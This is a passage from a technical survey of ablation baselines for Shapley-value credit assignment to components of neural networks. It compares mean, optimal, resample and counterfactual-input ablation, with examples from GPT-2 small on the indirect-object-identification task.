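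To estimate the values, they removed filters one by one in random orders. Once performance fell below a threshold, they counted all further contributions in that order as zero. The estimate therefore depends on the baseline in a second way, because a more damaging replacement pushes performance below the threshold sooner and so excludes more coalitions.

Removing the 10 filters with the highest values cut the network's accuracy from 74% to 38%, and removing the top 20 cut it to 8%. Removing 20 random filters made no difference. The scores identify filters that the network needs, at least under mean ablation. Like Fekete and Bjerva's check, this test doesn't cover other baselines. Ghorbani and Zou also apply the method to other metrics, including bias in face recognition.

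### When the mean is the best constant

Li and Janson explain when the mean is a good choice. Suppose the rest of the network is linear in the component's output h, so that the final output is Mh + b. The matrix M and the vector b may vary with the input, provided that M is independent of h. Replacing h with a constant a changes the output by M(a − h), and the expected squared size of this change is

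$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert M(a-h)\rVert^2 = (a-\mu)^\top\,\mathbb{E}[M^\top M]\,(a-\mu) + \mathbb{E}\,\lVert M(h-\mu)\rVert^2$$

where μ is the mean of h. The cross terms vanish because h − μ averages to zero. The last term doesn't depend on a, and the first is never negative and is zero at a = μ. No constant therefore does better than the mean.

If the rest of the network is nonlinear, the mean can be an arbitrarily bad baseline. Suppose a component outputs 3 on half of the inputs and −3 on the other half, and the next layer squares it. The result is always 9, so the sign of the component's output has no effect. The component's mean is 0, a value it never takes, and mean ablation changes the result from 9 to 0 on every input. Replacing the component with a constant 3 would change nothing. All of the damage from mean ablation is therefore spoofing, because there was no useful information to delete.

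### Optimal ablation

Optimal ablation, which Li and Janson introduced, extends the idea of the best constant to networks that aren't linear. They take the importance of a component to be the answer to a question: what is the best performance the model could have achieved without it? Write f(x) for the intact model's output on input x, and f_a(x) for its output when the constant a replaces the component. The optimal constant a* minimises the expected loss relative to the intact model:

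$$g(a) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathcal{L}\bigl(f_a(x), f(x)\bigr), \qquad a^* = \arg\min_a\, g(a)$$

For language models the loss is the KL divergence between the two predicted distributions.

No replacement that is independent of the input can have a lower expected loss than a*. Let R be any such replacement, fixed or random, such as zero, the mean, or an activation from another input drawn at random. Because R is independent of x, averaging the loss over inputs with R held at a value r gives g(r). The expected loss is then the average of g(r) over the possible values of R. By definition, a* minimizes g, so this average is at least g(a*).

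The guarantee holds only for the loss and inputs used to find a*. A constant that minimises KL divergence doesn't necessarily give the highest accuracy or the largest logit difference. The proof also doesn't cover counterfactual-input ablation, where the replacement depends on the prompt.

There is no formula for a*, so Li and Janson search for it by gradient descent. They start from the component's mean and adjust the constant on small batches of prompts to lower the loss, keeping the model's weights fixed. For an attention head, they fit the constant before the head's output matrix, so that it can only write in directions available to the head itself. Like many users of zero ablation, they don't ablate the first token.

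When Li and Janson ablated the components of GPT-2 small one at a time on IOI, the average loss was 0.0035 with optimal ablation, 0.0405 with mean ablation and 0.0584 with zero ablation. For the median component, the loss under optimal ablation was a third of that under mean ablation and a ninth of that under zero ablation. They attribute all of the extra loss under mean and zero ablation to spoofing, since the optimal constant carries no more information about the input than a mean or a zero does. They don't claim that optimal ablation removes spoofing completely, because if a component always carries strong and exact information, there may be no value that represents "unknown" to later layers.

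They also used the method to look for circuits made of edges, the connections that carry one component's output to another. GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges in their representation. They searched for the best circuit separately under each ablation method and compared the losses. At 1,000 edges, the loss with optimal ablation was 32% lower than with counterfactual-input ablation, 62% lower than with mean ablation and 88% lower than with resample ablation.

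The same experiments also compared the IOI circuit that Wang and colleagues had worked out by hand with circuits found by automatic search. Under mean, resample or counterfactual-input ablation, the search found smaller circuits with 84–85% less loss than the hand-made one. Under optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size had only 29% less loss. Li and Janson argue that the hand-made circuit contains the important parts, and that spoofing under the other methods makes it look worse than it is.

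This is plausible, but the fitting itself can also lower the loss. Using one constant per component in GPT-2 small means fitting 18,432 numbers, which could partly repair the network when most of it is ablated, instead of just standing in for the missing parts. Li and Janson limited this freedom by using the same constant at every token position and for every edge leaving a component, whereas the other replacements could vary by position. They also accept that optimal ablation may bring out mechanisms that the intact model doesn't use for the task, although they doubt that a model would have many such unused mechanisms.

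### Constants that depend on the coalition

Optimal ablation is difficult to use in a Shapley game because the best constant for a component depends on which other components are missing. The proof above applies to a larger set of ablated components only if we fit all their constants together for that set. A Shapley value involves a huge number of such sets, and there are at least three ways to deal with them.

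One can fit a single constant for each component while all the others are intact, and use it in every coalition. Or one can fit a single set of constants to minimise the average loss over randomly drawn coalitions. Both of these give an ordinary game with fixed baselines. If r is the list of constants and f_{S,r} is the network with r in place of everything outside S, then

$$v_{\text{fixed}}(S) = -\,\mathbb{E}_x\,\mathcal{L}\bigl(f_{S,r}(x), f(x)\bigr)$$

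The remaining option is to refit all the constants for each coalition:

$$v_{\text{refit}}(S) = -\min_{r}\,\mathbb{E}_x\,\mathcal{L}\bigl(f_{S,r}(x), f(x)\bigr)$$

A small example shows how much the choice matters. Suppose a network has three components, A, B and C. A always outputs 1. B and C always output the same value, which is 1 on half of the inputs and −1 on the other half. The network outputs A + B × C, which is always 2, and the loss is the squared difference between the output and 2.

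| How one fits the constants | Constants for A, B and C | Credit of A | Credit of B | Credit of C | v(N) − v(∅) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One component ablated at a time | 1, 0, 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Over random coalitions | 11/6, 0, 0 | −5/12 | 2/9 | 2/9 | 1/36 |
| Refitted for each coalition | vary | −1/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 0 |

If we fit each constant with the other components intact, the best constants are the means, so this game is the same as mean ablation. A carries no information and gets no credit, while B and C share the credit for the product.

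With refitting, A's credit becomes negative. In the coalition that contains only B, the product can't be right on every input because C is missing. The best fit sets C to 0 and A to 2, which makes the output correct every time. When A joins the coalition, its real output of 1 replaces the more useful 2, and the loss rises from 0 to 1. The same thing can happen in any network. If a component writes the same vector on every input, its credit under refitting can never be positive, because refitting could have produced that vector anyway and may have found a better one. The credit then partly measures how useful an adjustable constant would be in the component's place.

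Refitting also changes the total that the components divide. With every component ablated, the constants produce the correct output of 2, so v(∅) equals v(N) and the total is zero. On a real task, the right answer varies between inputs, so constants can't reproduce it, but they can still push an ablated network towards the most common answers.

Another drawback of refitting the constants is that a marginal contribution no longer isolates one component. When component i joins a coalition S, the constants of the other missing components also change, so v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) mixes the effect of i with the effect of changing those constants. The Shapley formula still applies, and the credits still add up to v(N) − v(∅).

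Refitting the constants for each coalition also takes a lot of compute. For GPT-2 small's 156 components, a thousand random orders would require up to 155,000 separate fits. Li and Janson ruled out refitting for the same reason in circuit searches that test one candidate after another. Instead, they trained the constants together with the circuit, ablating a different random selection of edges at each step. This resembles fitting over random coalitions, except that the selections gradually settle on a single circuit, so the constants suit that circuit rather than the wide range of coalitions in a Shapley value.

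Retraining the weights would be an extreme form of refitting. *Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) points out that when the players are parts of an architecture, computing a single v(S) could require training a whole network. Such a game measures what a network with the parts in S could learn, rather than how one particular trained network works.

Fitting one constant per component while the other components are intact takes the least compute, but these constants are optimal only when a single component is missing, and that case has little weight in a Shapley value. The constants are not guaranteed to do better than means in the other cases that the value averages over.

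*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for methods that locate circuits, provides some evidence that constants lose much of their advantage when they are fitted in advance. Training the constants jointly with the circuit required too much compute, so Mueller and colleagues fitted them once and then used them to score edges with a fast gradient approximation. On IOI in GPT-2 small, the resulting circuits deviated from the full model by 0.30 on a scale where 0 is best, compared with 0.29 for circuits found with means and 0.03 for those found with counterfactual inputs.

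Part of the gap to the counterfactual circuits arises because the benchmark tests every circuit with counterfactual replacements. In a model trained to contain a known IOI circuit, Mueller and colleagues could instead check which edges each method recovered. On a scale where 1 is perfect, means scored 0.78, fitted constants 0.77 and counterfactual inputs 0.73. In both tests the fitted constants did about as well as plain means. But each edge score approximates the effect of ablating that edge alone, so we can infer little from these results about coalitions in which most of the network is missing.

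Fitting over random coalitions seems the best compromise for a Shapley value, particularly if every coalition size is equally likely, as in the Shapley formula. The constants then have the lowest average loss of any fixed set over those coalitions, and each marginal contribution still compares two networks that differ in only one component. However, the constants can still compensate for other missing components. In the example, three of the four coalitions without A also lack B or C, so A's constant rises from 1 to 11/6 to make up for the missing product, and A's credit is even lower than with refitting.

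### Baselines learned for Shapley values

Several groups have looked for baselines specifically for Shapley values in which the players are input features. They disagree about what the baseline should achieve.

In *A Baseline for Shapley Values in MLPs* (2020), Izzo, Lipani and colleagues choose a baseline that puts the model's output exactly at the decision threshold. If a bank refuses applicants whose predicted risk of default is above 0.5, the baseline is an input with a predicted risk of 0.5. The Shapley values then divide an applicant's distance from the threshold among the features. Many inputs give an output of 0.5, so Izzo and colleagues narrow the choice by placing every feature at a matching point of its own distribution. In a test on credit card data, their baseline ranked features better than zeros, averages or random samples did, but random samples did best on synthetic data.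 The computation needed to find the baseline grows exponentially with the number of hidden layers. The same idea could apply to components, with a baseline that gives the fully ablated model a logit difference of zero on IOI.

Lu (2025), in *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations*, argues that a replacement should carry no information about the label. For example, a classifier labels the film review "plot is fun but confusing" as negative. One can measure the importance of "plot" by replacing it with another word. With "confusing" replaced by "brief", the classifier gives "plot is fun but brief" a 3% probability of being negative, but gives "practice is fun but brief" 51%. Because "practice" makes the review look more negative than "plot" does, "plot" appears to count against the negative label. Lu still samples replacements but weights them according to the model's uncertainty about the label,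 which avoids having to find a single neutral constant.

In the work closest to optimal ablation, *Can We Faithfully Represent Absence States to Compute Shapley Values*, Ren, Zhou and colleagues (2021) learn a baseline value for each feature by gradient descent. They look for the baseline that explains the model with the fewest interactions, rather than the one that minimises the loss, on the grounds that a wrong baseline makes a simple model look complicated.

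They illustrate this with the function w(p − 2)(q − 3), which equals w at p = 3 and q = 4. With baselines of 2 for p and 3 for q, the function is zero unless both features are present. The only effect is therefore an interaction of w, which is split equally, giving each feature a Shapley value of w/2. With baselines of 1 and 1, the function equals 2w with neither feature present, −2w with only p, −w with only q, and w with both. The individual effects are now −4w for p and −3w for q, and the interaction is 6w. Half of the interaction goes to each feature, so p gets a Shapley value of −w and q gets zero.

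A wrong baseline thus makes an effect that needs many features look like several effects that each need only a few. Ren and colleagues therefore train the baseline to keep marginal contributions in small coalitions as close to zero as possible. On artificial functions made of sums, differences and products, their method gave the correct Shapley value for every feature, compared with 83% of features for zero baselines and 73% for mean baselines. On a decision tree for images of digits, their method scored 97%, and zero and mean baselines both scored 93%. The results on the artificial functions are less impressive than they look, because the "correct" values there come from the same principle of fewest interactions that the method optimises.

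Using this method on network components would also create a problem with backup heads. They contribute mainly in small coalitions, and training would adjust the baseline to remove such contributions, as if a bad baseline had caused them.

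## Resample ablation

Resample ablation replaces a component's value with the value it takes on another, randomly drawn input. The replacement is therefore one the component actually produces, which may not be true of zero, a mean or a fitted constant. The replacement also varies from draw to draw, so v(S) becomes an average over draws.

Let x be the prompt of interest and x′ a *donor*, a prompt drawn at random from a reference set. One runs the intact network on x′ and stores every component's output. One then runs the network on x, with the stored outputs in place of every component outside S. If m(x, S, x′) is the metric of that run, then

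$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}_{x'}\bigl[m(x, S, x')\bigr]$$

The metric is always computed using the correct answer for x. On IOI, if x mentions John and Mary, the metric compares the logits of "John" and "Mary" even when the donor prompt mentions two other people.

Donors often differ in length from the prompt, so their token positions don't line up. Li and Janson use only the first part of a longer donor and add padding to the start of a shorter one. They chose this alignment after trying others.

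### Averaging over donors

Each donor defines an ordinary game with fixed baselines, v_{x′}(S) = m(x, S, x′). The resampling game is the average of these games. By linearity, its Shapley values are the averages of theirs:

$$\phi_i(v) = \mathbb{E}_{x'}\bigl[\phi_i(v_{x'})\bigr]$$

Merrick and Taly (2019), in *The Explanation Game*, prove for input features that a resampled Shapley value is the average of the Shapley values from single-donor games. Their proof relies only on linearity, so it works for components too. In each single-donor game, the credits add up to the difference between the score on x and the score with every component taken from x′. A resampled Shapley value therefore averages many comparisons, each between x and one other prompt.

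Averaging a component's credit over donors can hide how much that credit varies from donor to donor. In the linear example above, component C always outputs 1, so it gets zero credit against every donor. Another component might vary widely between prompts but output its average value on this one. Its mean credit would also be zero, but its credits against individual donors would be large, some positive and some negative. Reporting the spread along with the mean would distinguish the two components.

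Merrick and Taly found such a case in a model that predicts hourly bike rentals from five features. For one prediction of 210 rentals, the hour of the day had a mean credit of 3, compared with 47 for temperature. Yet the hour had the largest absolute credit of any feature against more than 60% of the reference inputs.

One proposal is to group references that give similar credits. In an income model, one person's education had a mean credit of −0.01 across all references, but −0.47 against a group containing 2.1% of them. Grouping donors in the same way could show that a head matters only when, for example, the donor has the two names in the opposite order.

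### One donor or many

When two or more components are missing, they can all take their outputs from the same donor (*joint* resampling), or each can have its own donor (*independent* resampling). The two methods give the same leave-one-out effects because they differ only in coalitions that lack at least two components. Those coalitions have 155/156 of the weight in a Shapley value for GPT-2 small.

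Suppose a network outputs y = a × b, where the components a and b are both +1 on half of the inputs and both −1 on the other half. The metric is y itself, which is 1 on every input. On an input where both are +1, the games are:

| Replacement | v(∅) | v({a}) | v({b}) | v(N) | Credit of a | Credit of b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Independent resampling | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
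| Joint resampling | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

When one component is missing, its replacement is equally likely to be +1 or −1, so the average output is 0 under either kind of resampling. When both are missing, independently drawn replacements have opposite signs half of the time, and the average output is again 0. Jointly drawn replacements always have the same sign, so the output is always 1. Under joint resampling, component a therefore lowers the average output by 1 when it joins first and raises it by 1 when it joins second, so its average credit is zero.

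The spread over donors doesn't reveal this cancellation, because a's credit is zero against every donor. Against a donor with both parts at −1, a's marginal contributions are −2 and +2, which average to zero, and against a donor with both at +1, they are both zero. Only the marginal contributions at different coalition sizes show that a affects the output.

MacLeod, Nitishinskaya and Shlegeris use the gap between joint and independent averages to measure how strongly two parts of a model interact. For a product of the two parts, this gap is their covariance, which is 1 here. The two values of v(∅) differ by the same amount, and so do the totals divided among the components.

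Joint resampling divides among the components the difference between the score on this prompt and the score on other prompts, which is zero here. Independent resampling measures how much performance the network loses when its components no longer respond to the same input, and this network works only when a and b agree. Both measurements are sensible, but the second seems closer to what people usually mean when they ask which components are responsible for a behavior.

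The problem with joint resampling is most serious when many donors have the same correct answer as x. In a balanced yes-or-no task, half of the donors do, so a fully ablated network still gets many answers right. In IOI with many possible names, a random donor rarely has the same correct name as x, and the two methods should differ less for this reason.

Independent resampling has drawbacks too. With 78 components missing, the network receives activations from up to 78 other prompts at once, which probably conflict more than activations from a single prompt. The result also depends on how the network is divided into players. If an attention head is split into two players, its halves are resampled from different prompts, which can change v(∅) even though the network is the same. Under joint resampling, the split doesn't change v(∅).

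There are also options in between. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing*, a method for testing explanations of what a network does, uses one random input for all the unimportant components that feed directly into a given component, then draws a new one for the next component. A Shapley study could likewise use one donor per layer. A paper that reports only "resample ablation", without saying how it assigns donors, does not fully define its Shapley game.

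### The average score and the score at the average

Mean ablation averages a component's activations and then computes the metric once. Resampling computes the metric for each donor and then averages the results. The two methods usually give different values when the metric is nonlinear.

To see where the difference comes from, suppose each missing component j outputs a single number r_j with mean μ_j. Let g(r) be the metric as a function of these numbers, with the components in S running normally. Expanding g around the means gives

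$$\mathbb{E}[g(r)] \approx g(\mu) + \frac{1}{2}\sum_{j \notin S}\sum_{k \notin S} \frac{\partial^2 g}{\partial r_j\,\partial r_k}\,\mathrm{Cov}(r_j, r_k)$$

The first-order terms vanish because each r_j − μ_j averages to zero. Mean ablation keeps only g(μ). Independent resampling adds the terms with j = k, which depend on how much each component varies. Joint resampling also adds the terms for pairs of different components. The formula is exact when g is quadratic, as in the product example, where the pair terms add up to 1. In a real network it is only a rough approximation, because activations vary too much between prompts for a second-order expansion to be accurate.

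Averaging the metric can take many more forward passes. Mean ablation needs one run per coalition for each prompt, whereas averaging over 100 donors in every coalition needs 100. Fortunately, one can draw a random order and a random donor together and treat the resulting marginal contributions as a single sample. Merrick and Taly show that the average over N such samples is unbiased, with a 95% confidence interval of

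$$\bar{\phi}_i \pm 1.96\,\frac{\mathrm{SD}}{\sqrt{N}}$$

where SD is the standard deviation of component i's marginal contributions across the samples. The interval covers the noise from the orders as well as the noise from the donors. For GPT-2 small, each sample takes 156 runs and one more to store the donor's activations, so it requires almost no more computation than an order under mean ablation. The real cost is that the credits vary more from sample to sample, so a precise estimate needs more samples.

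It helps to keep the same donor throughout an order, because each marginal contribution then compares two runs that differ in only one component. Drawing a new donor for every coalition would still give unbiased estimates, but each difference would also include noise from every other missing component. With independent resampling, one can assign each component its own donor at the start of the order and keep it until the end.

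A small sample of references can give an attribution the wrong sign. With 100 references, Merrick and Taly estimated the hour's attribution in the bike model at −10, with a confidence interval from −36 to 15. With the full test set, the interval was 0.0 to 5.1. The official software for KernelSHAP, a popular Shapley method that jointly resamples input features, warns users who supply more than 100 references. Staying under that limit saves computing time but makes the estimates less precise.

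### The causal scrubbing argument

Redwood Research's main argument for resampling is that it directly tests whether later layers depend on which of a component's outputs goes with which input. It breaks that link but preserves the distribution of outputs, which later layers may rely on even when the component doesn't matter to the task. Testing whether the network uses the component's output at all would be less useful. One could do this by replacing the output with huge numbers, but that would usually wreck the network, even if the component had nothing to do with the task.

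Zero and mean ablation also break the link, but they change the distribution. Redwood Research objects that these methods move the network away from its normal states in an unprincipled way, affect performance unpredictably, and remove variation that the network may need. The earlier example of a component that outputs 3 or −3 before a squaring step supports the last point. Replacing the output with its mean changes the squared result, while resampling always leaves it at 9 and so correctly gives the component no credit.

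This is a good argument for using resampling to test whether a component is irrelevant. If the network does not use the relationship between the component's output and the input, resampling that output should leave the network's average performance unchanged. But performance can also stay unchanged when the component matters. *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* reports that resampling can fail to reject false hypotheses because effects cancel. In the product example, jointly resampling a and b never changes the output, so the test would accept the false hypothesis that neither matters.

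A Shapley value also has to measure how much a component matters, which the argument barely covers. Suppose the classifier in the earlier two-input example gives the right class a probability of 0.99 instead of 1, and the two inputs are equally common. With resampling, half of the donors supply the correct signal, giving a log loss of 0.01, and half supply the wrong one, giving a loss of 4.6. The average loss is 2.3, more than three times the loss of 0.69 from removing the signal without inserting another.

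Such spoofing seems common in GPT-2 small. When Li and Janson ablated its components one at a time on IOI, resampling raised the loss by 0.0559 on average, more than mean ablation and almost as much as zero ablation. For the median component, the loss under optimal ablation was 17.7% of the loss under resampling. Li and Janson attribute the rest to spoofing, as they do for mean and zero ablation.

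### Real activations in unreal combinations

Resampling preserves the distribution of each component's outputs, and joint resampling also preserves the relations among the removed components. Neither preserves the relations between removed and kept components. A coalition missing half of the network combines activations from two prompts into a state that may never arise on any single prompt.

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show how easily combining neuron values from different inputs can produce activations outside the natural region. Suppose the natural activations of two neurons fill a disc of radius r around the origin, and one input gives (r, 0) while another gives (0, r). Taking the first neuron's value from the first input and the second neuron's value from the second gives (r, r), which is outside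 the disc, about 1.41r from its center. They prove that, with enough draws, mixing coordinates leaves the natural region unless that region is a box aligned with the neurons' axes, where each neuron can take any value in its range whatever the others do.

An unnatural state can be harmless, but Grant and colleagues show in small synthetic networks that it may activate pathways the network doesn't normally use. In a Shapley average, components on such a pathway would then get credit for effects they never have in the intact network.

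Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, looked for this in real language models. They replaced activations using pairs of prompts that differ in one property, such as whether the subject is singular or plural. An intervention succeeded if the model switched to the other prompt's answer. They then forced later neurons back into their normal ranges to see whether the success depended on abnormal activity. In GPT-2 small and two Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successes did. In Qwen2.5-7B, the figure was about 30% on the singular-or-plural task for one type of intervention, which Liu and Chen had restricted to avoid the directions that normally carry the information.

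The low figures are somewhat reassuring, but they may not carry over to Shapley values, because the prompts in each pair were closely matched and each intervention changed only one position in one layer. A random donor differs from the prompt in many more ways, and a typical coalition replaces dozens of components. The check is also poor at detecting combinations that are abnormal even though each neuron stays within its usual range, and mixing two prompts tends to produce such combinations.

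Measuring how far a replaced activation lies from natural ones doesn't solve the problem either. Liu and Chen planted hidden pathways in the models so they knew which successful interventions relied on them. On a task about the pronouns "he" and "she", two standard distance measures were worse than chance at identifying these interventions. Interventions that worked through a hidden pathway tended to be closer to natural activations than those that worked normally.

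### Why conditional sampling fails inside a network

Conditional sampling is the usual remedy for unnatural combinations of input features. For components, it would mean using only donors whose activations match those of the kept components:

$$v_{\text{cond}}(S) = \mathbb{E}_{x'}\bigl[m(x, S, x') \mid h_j(x') = h_j(x) \text{ for all } j \in S\bigr]$$

where h_j(x) is the output of component j in the intact run on x.

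Inside a network, this condition is far too strict. Attention gives some weight to every token it can reach, so a head's outputs across all positions usually depend on the whole prompt. An MLP layer's outputs also vary with the tokens at those positions. Two different prompts will therefore almost never give a component exactly the same outputs, so if even one component is kept, the only matching donor is almost always x itself. Resampling from x gives every missing component its original output, so the ablation removes nothing.

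The consequences for the Shapley value are drastic. Every coalition with at least one member scores the same as the intact network, so the first component to join gets all the credit and later ones get none. Each of GPT-2 small's 156 components joins first in 1/156 of all orders, and therefore

$$\phi_i = \frac{v(N) - v(\varnothing)}{156}$$

for every component. A head that does most of the task gets the same credit as one that later layers ignore completely. These credits satisfy all four axioms, but they reveal nothing about which components matter.

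The problem is milder for input features, but conditional sampling can still credit a feature that the model ignores, as in the earlier y² example. Merrick and Taly prove that joint and independent resampling always assign such a feature zero attribution.

Conditional sampling also no longer allows a simple average over donors, because the set of eligible donors changes with S. It is unclear, too, which activations to match. In an ablated run, a kept component may receive an altered stream and output something it never outputs on any real prompt. Matching its output in the intact run avoids this difficulty, but then donors are matched on activations that the ablated network no longer has.

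Requiring only an approximate match would leave more donors, but the credits would then depend on the tolerance. A strict tolerance gives nearly equal credits, and a very loose one amounts to ordinary joint resampling.

A better option is to match donors on a few chosen features of the prompt and let everything else vary. Redwood Research does this for the components that are important under a hypothesis. If the hypothesis is that a component checks whether a number is greater than 3, its replacement can come from any input on which that check has the same result. A Shapley game has no hypothesis to determine what to match, so whoever defines the game has to decide which features the donor should share with the prompt.

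## Counterfactual-input ablation

Counterfactual-input ablation replaces a component's output with its output on one chosen prompt, which differs from the original in the feature under study. It works like resampling, except that the prompt x has a single hand-picked donor x′. The value of a coalition is therefore the metric of one run, with no average over donors:

$$v(S) = m(x, S, x')$$

The component's outputs on x′ replace its outputs on x position by position, so x and x′ need the same number of tokens. Researchers usually average the results over many pairs.

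Two kinds of prompt pair are common for IOI. For the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", the correct answer is "John". In a *name-swap* pair, the counterfactual prompt replaces the second "Mary" with "John", so the correct answer becomes "Mary". In an *unrelated-names* pair, the counterfactual prompt uses three different new names, as in "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Carol gave the apple to".

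### What the empty coalition computes

The final residual stream is the sum of the token embeddings (the tokens' initial vectors) and the outputs of all components. If all of these come from the run on x′, the network gives the same output as on x′, and the Shapley values divide the difference between its outputs on x and x′. If the embeddings still come from x, the empty coalition mixes the two runs, and its final residual stream may not match that of any prompt.

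For many language tasks, keeping the embeddings doesn't change v(∅), because the prediction depends only on the stream at the last position, where x and x′ have the same token. All the IOI prompts above, for example, end in "to". The mixture matters when the last tokens differ, as in "The key" and "The keys", where the model has to continue with "is" or "are".

Replacing the embeddings requires counting them as a player, since v(N) must still be the score on x. In a coalition without the embeddings, the whole stream comes from x′, so the kept components reproduce their outputs on x′ and v(S) equals v(∅). A component therefore receives credit only in orders where the embeddings join before it. If the components' effects are additive, the embeddings receive half of the total and every component's credit halves. Otherwise, the ranking can also change, because these orders put more weight on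 large coalitions.

Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, measured the total for a game whose players are the 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small. Overwriting every head lowered the logit difference by an average of 3.68 across 1,000 unrelated-names pairs. With name-swap pairs, the total should be about twice as large, because the swapped prompt is itself an IOI prompt with the opposite answer, so v(∅) is around −3.56 instead of 0. About half of the larger total comes from the replacement's support for the wrong name, which is a form of spoofing.

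Overwriting only the 26 heads of the known IOI circuit lowered the logit difference by 4.75, which is more than overwriting all 144 heads did, because overwriting the other 118 after the circuit raised it by 1.08. When the circuit was intact, overwriting those 118 heads lowered the logit difference by 1.44. If the circuit and the other heads are treated as two players, the circuit's Shapley value is about 3.5 and that of the other heads is about 0.2. The other heads' value is small because it averages their helpful effect when the circuit is intact and their harmful effect when it is overwritten.

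### How the pair determines the credits

If a component has the same output on x and x′, replacing one output with the other changes nothing, so the component's leave-one-out effect is zero. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of pairing "Angela Merkel is the leader of" with "Joe Biden is the leader of". Patching between these prompts can reveal components that distinguish the two people, but not components that recognise a political leader or prepare the model to name a country.

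The Shapley value is also zero if the component's output stays the same in every partly ablated run. This always holds at positions before the first changed token, because activations in GPT-style models depend only on the current and earlier tokens, which are the same in both prompts up to that point. At later positions, a component's output can change in a partly ablated run even if it is the same on both prompts. Suppose a component outputs 1 when two earlier components, A and B, carry the same name and 0 otherwise, and the metric is this output. A and B both carry "Mary" on x and "Alice" on x′, so the output is 1 on both prompts. If only one of them keeps its activation from x, the names differ and the comparing component, unless it is ablated too, outputs 0. Its Shapley value is −1/3, and A and B get 1/6 each.

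Different prompt pairs can trace different parts of the same behavior. In Heimersheim and Nanda's example, pairing "The Colosseum is in" with the same phrase in Italian traces where the model stores the language, while pairing it with "The Louvre is in" traces how the model identifies the landmark and recalls its location.

On IOI, the choice of pair affects which heads appear to matter. In the circuit that Wang and colleagues described, several early heads, including the *induction heads*, detect that a name has appeared before. *S-inhibition heads* use this to steer *name-mover heads* away from the repeated name, and the name movers copy the other name to the output. When Vaidvanathan and colleagues overwrote one head at a time using unrelated-names pairs, overwriting one of the induction heads lowered the logit difference by 1.08, the second-largest effect. With name-swap pairs, all four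 induction heads fell outside the top 26, probably because both prompts in a name-swap pair repeat a name, so heads that detect repetition behave similarly on both.

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, worked in the opposite direction, copying one head's output from the run on x into a run on x′. They counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average. Using logit difference and name-swap pairs, they detected three of the four S-inhibition heads but only one of the three name movers. With pairs that change both names in the first clause to random ones but keep the second mention of the repeated name, they detected all three name movers and two *negative name movers*, which lower the right answer's logit, but no S-inhibition heads. This makes sense because "John" is absent from these x′ prompts.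 A restored S-inhibition head has no right name to steer towards, whereas a restored name mover writes "John" directly.

The mechanism found isn't always so sensitive to the choice of input pair. *Induction Meets Biology* (2026) altered protein sequences in several ways to look for circuits that recognise repeated segments in ESM-3, a protein language model. Circuits found with one type of alteration were largely contained in those found with the others. The type of alteration affected how compact the circuits were more than it affected the underlying mechanism.

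### The two directions of patching

*Activation patching* means copying activations from one run into another. *Noising* replaces a component's activation in the run on x with its activation from the run on x′, and *denoising* replaces its activation in the run on x′ with the one from x. Heimersheim and Nanda explain that noising tests whether a component is necessary for a behavior, and denoising tests whether it is sufficient to restore that behavior.

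Their example is a circuit with two components, A and B. If the right answer requires both, noising either one loses the answer, but denoising only one does not restore it. If one is enough, as with a backup head, denoising either one restores the answer, but noising only one has no effect. In both circuits, A and B each have a Shapley value of 1/2. Averaging the noising and denoising effects therefore finds components that one of the two methods would miss, but it no longer shows whether both components are required or either one is enough.

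Vaidvanathan and colleagues describe the same comparison for a single head and the rest of the model. One can treat it as a game with two players, the head i and everything else R. Denoising gives the head's marginal contribution when it joins first, and noising gives its marginal contribution when it joins last:

$$D_i = v(\{i\}) - v(\varnothing), \qquad N_i = v(\{i,R\}) - v(\{R\}), \qquad \phi_i = \frac{D_i + N_i}{2}$$

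The gap N_i − D_i is the interaction between the head and the rest of the model. The table gives the two effects that Vaidvanathan and colleagues measured with unrelated-names pairs, and their average. L9H9 means head 9 in layer 9, counting from zero.

| Head | Role | Denoising (joins first) | Noising (joins last) | Two-player Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L9H9 | Name mover | 2.58 | 0.29 | 1.43 |
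| L9H6 | Name mover | 1.09 | −0.47 | 0.31 |
| L8H6 | S-inhibition | −0.02 | 1.21 | 0.60 |
| L5H5 | Induction | 0.02 | 1.08 | 0.55 |
| L10H7 | Negative name mover | −1.61 | −1.25 | −1.43 |

L9H9 ranks first of all 144 heads under denoising but twelfth under noising. L8H6 ranks first under noising but 133rd under denoising, because restoring it alone gives the later heads no useful input. Both kinds of head count as important under the averages, but each head's average comes from a separate game, so the averages don't add up to the total of 3.68.

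Noising and denoising agree better when x and x′ are similar. Vaidvanathan and colleagues prove that the interaction is at most the product of the size of the change in the head's output, the size of the change in the rest of the stream, and the maximum curvature of the later computation, so it is zero if the later computation is linear. On IOI in GPT-2 small, the rank correlation between noising and denoising was 0.92 with name-swap pairs and 0.51 with unrelated-names pairs. In GPT-2 medium, it was 0.15 with unrelated-names pairs. A close pair makes the averaging over coalitions matter less, but it may hide parts of the mechanism, as name swaps hide the induction heads.

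With many players, noising component i still gives its marginal contribution when it joins last, because all the other components are running normally. But denoising i no longer gives exactly its marginal contribution when it joins first. When i joins an empty coalition, every other component stays fixed at its output on x′, so i can affect the prediction only by writing directly to the final stream. Denoising also lets later components respond to i.

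A mirror-image game makes the first marginal contribution match denoising. In this game, the network runs on x′, components in S take their stored outputs from x, and the rest run normally. The last marginal contribution no longer matches noising, because the later components are fixed at their stored outputs. In either game, the Shapley value averages the first and last marginal contributions with all those in between. The two games can give different credits for the same pair of prompts, so researchers should state which one they use.

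### Three channels of one attention head

The three-player game in *Circuit Fingerprints*, between the query, key and value channels of one head (Q, K and V), also uses paired prompts. With v_Q for the value of the coalition containing only the query channel, and so on, the query's Shapley value is

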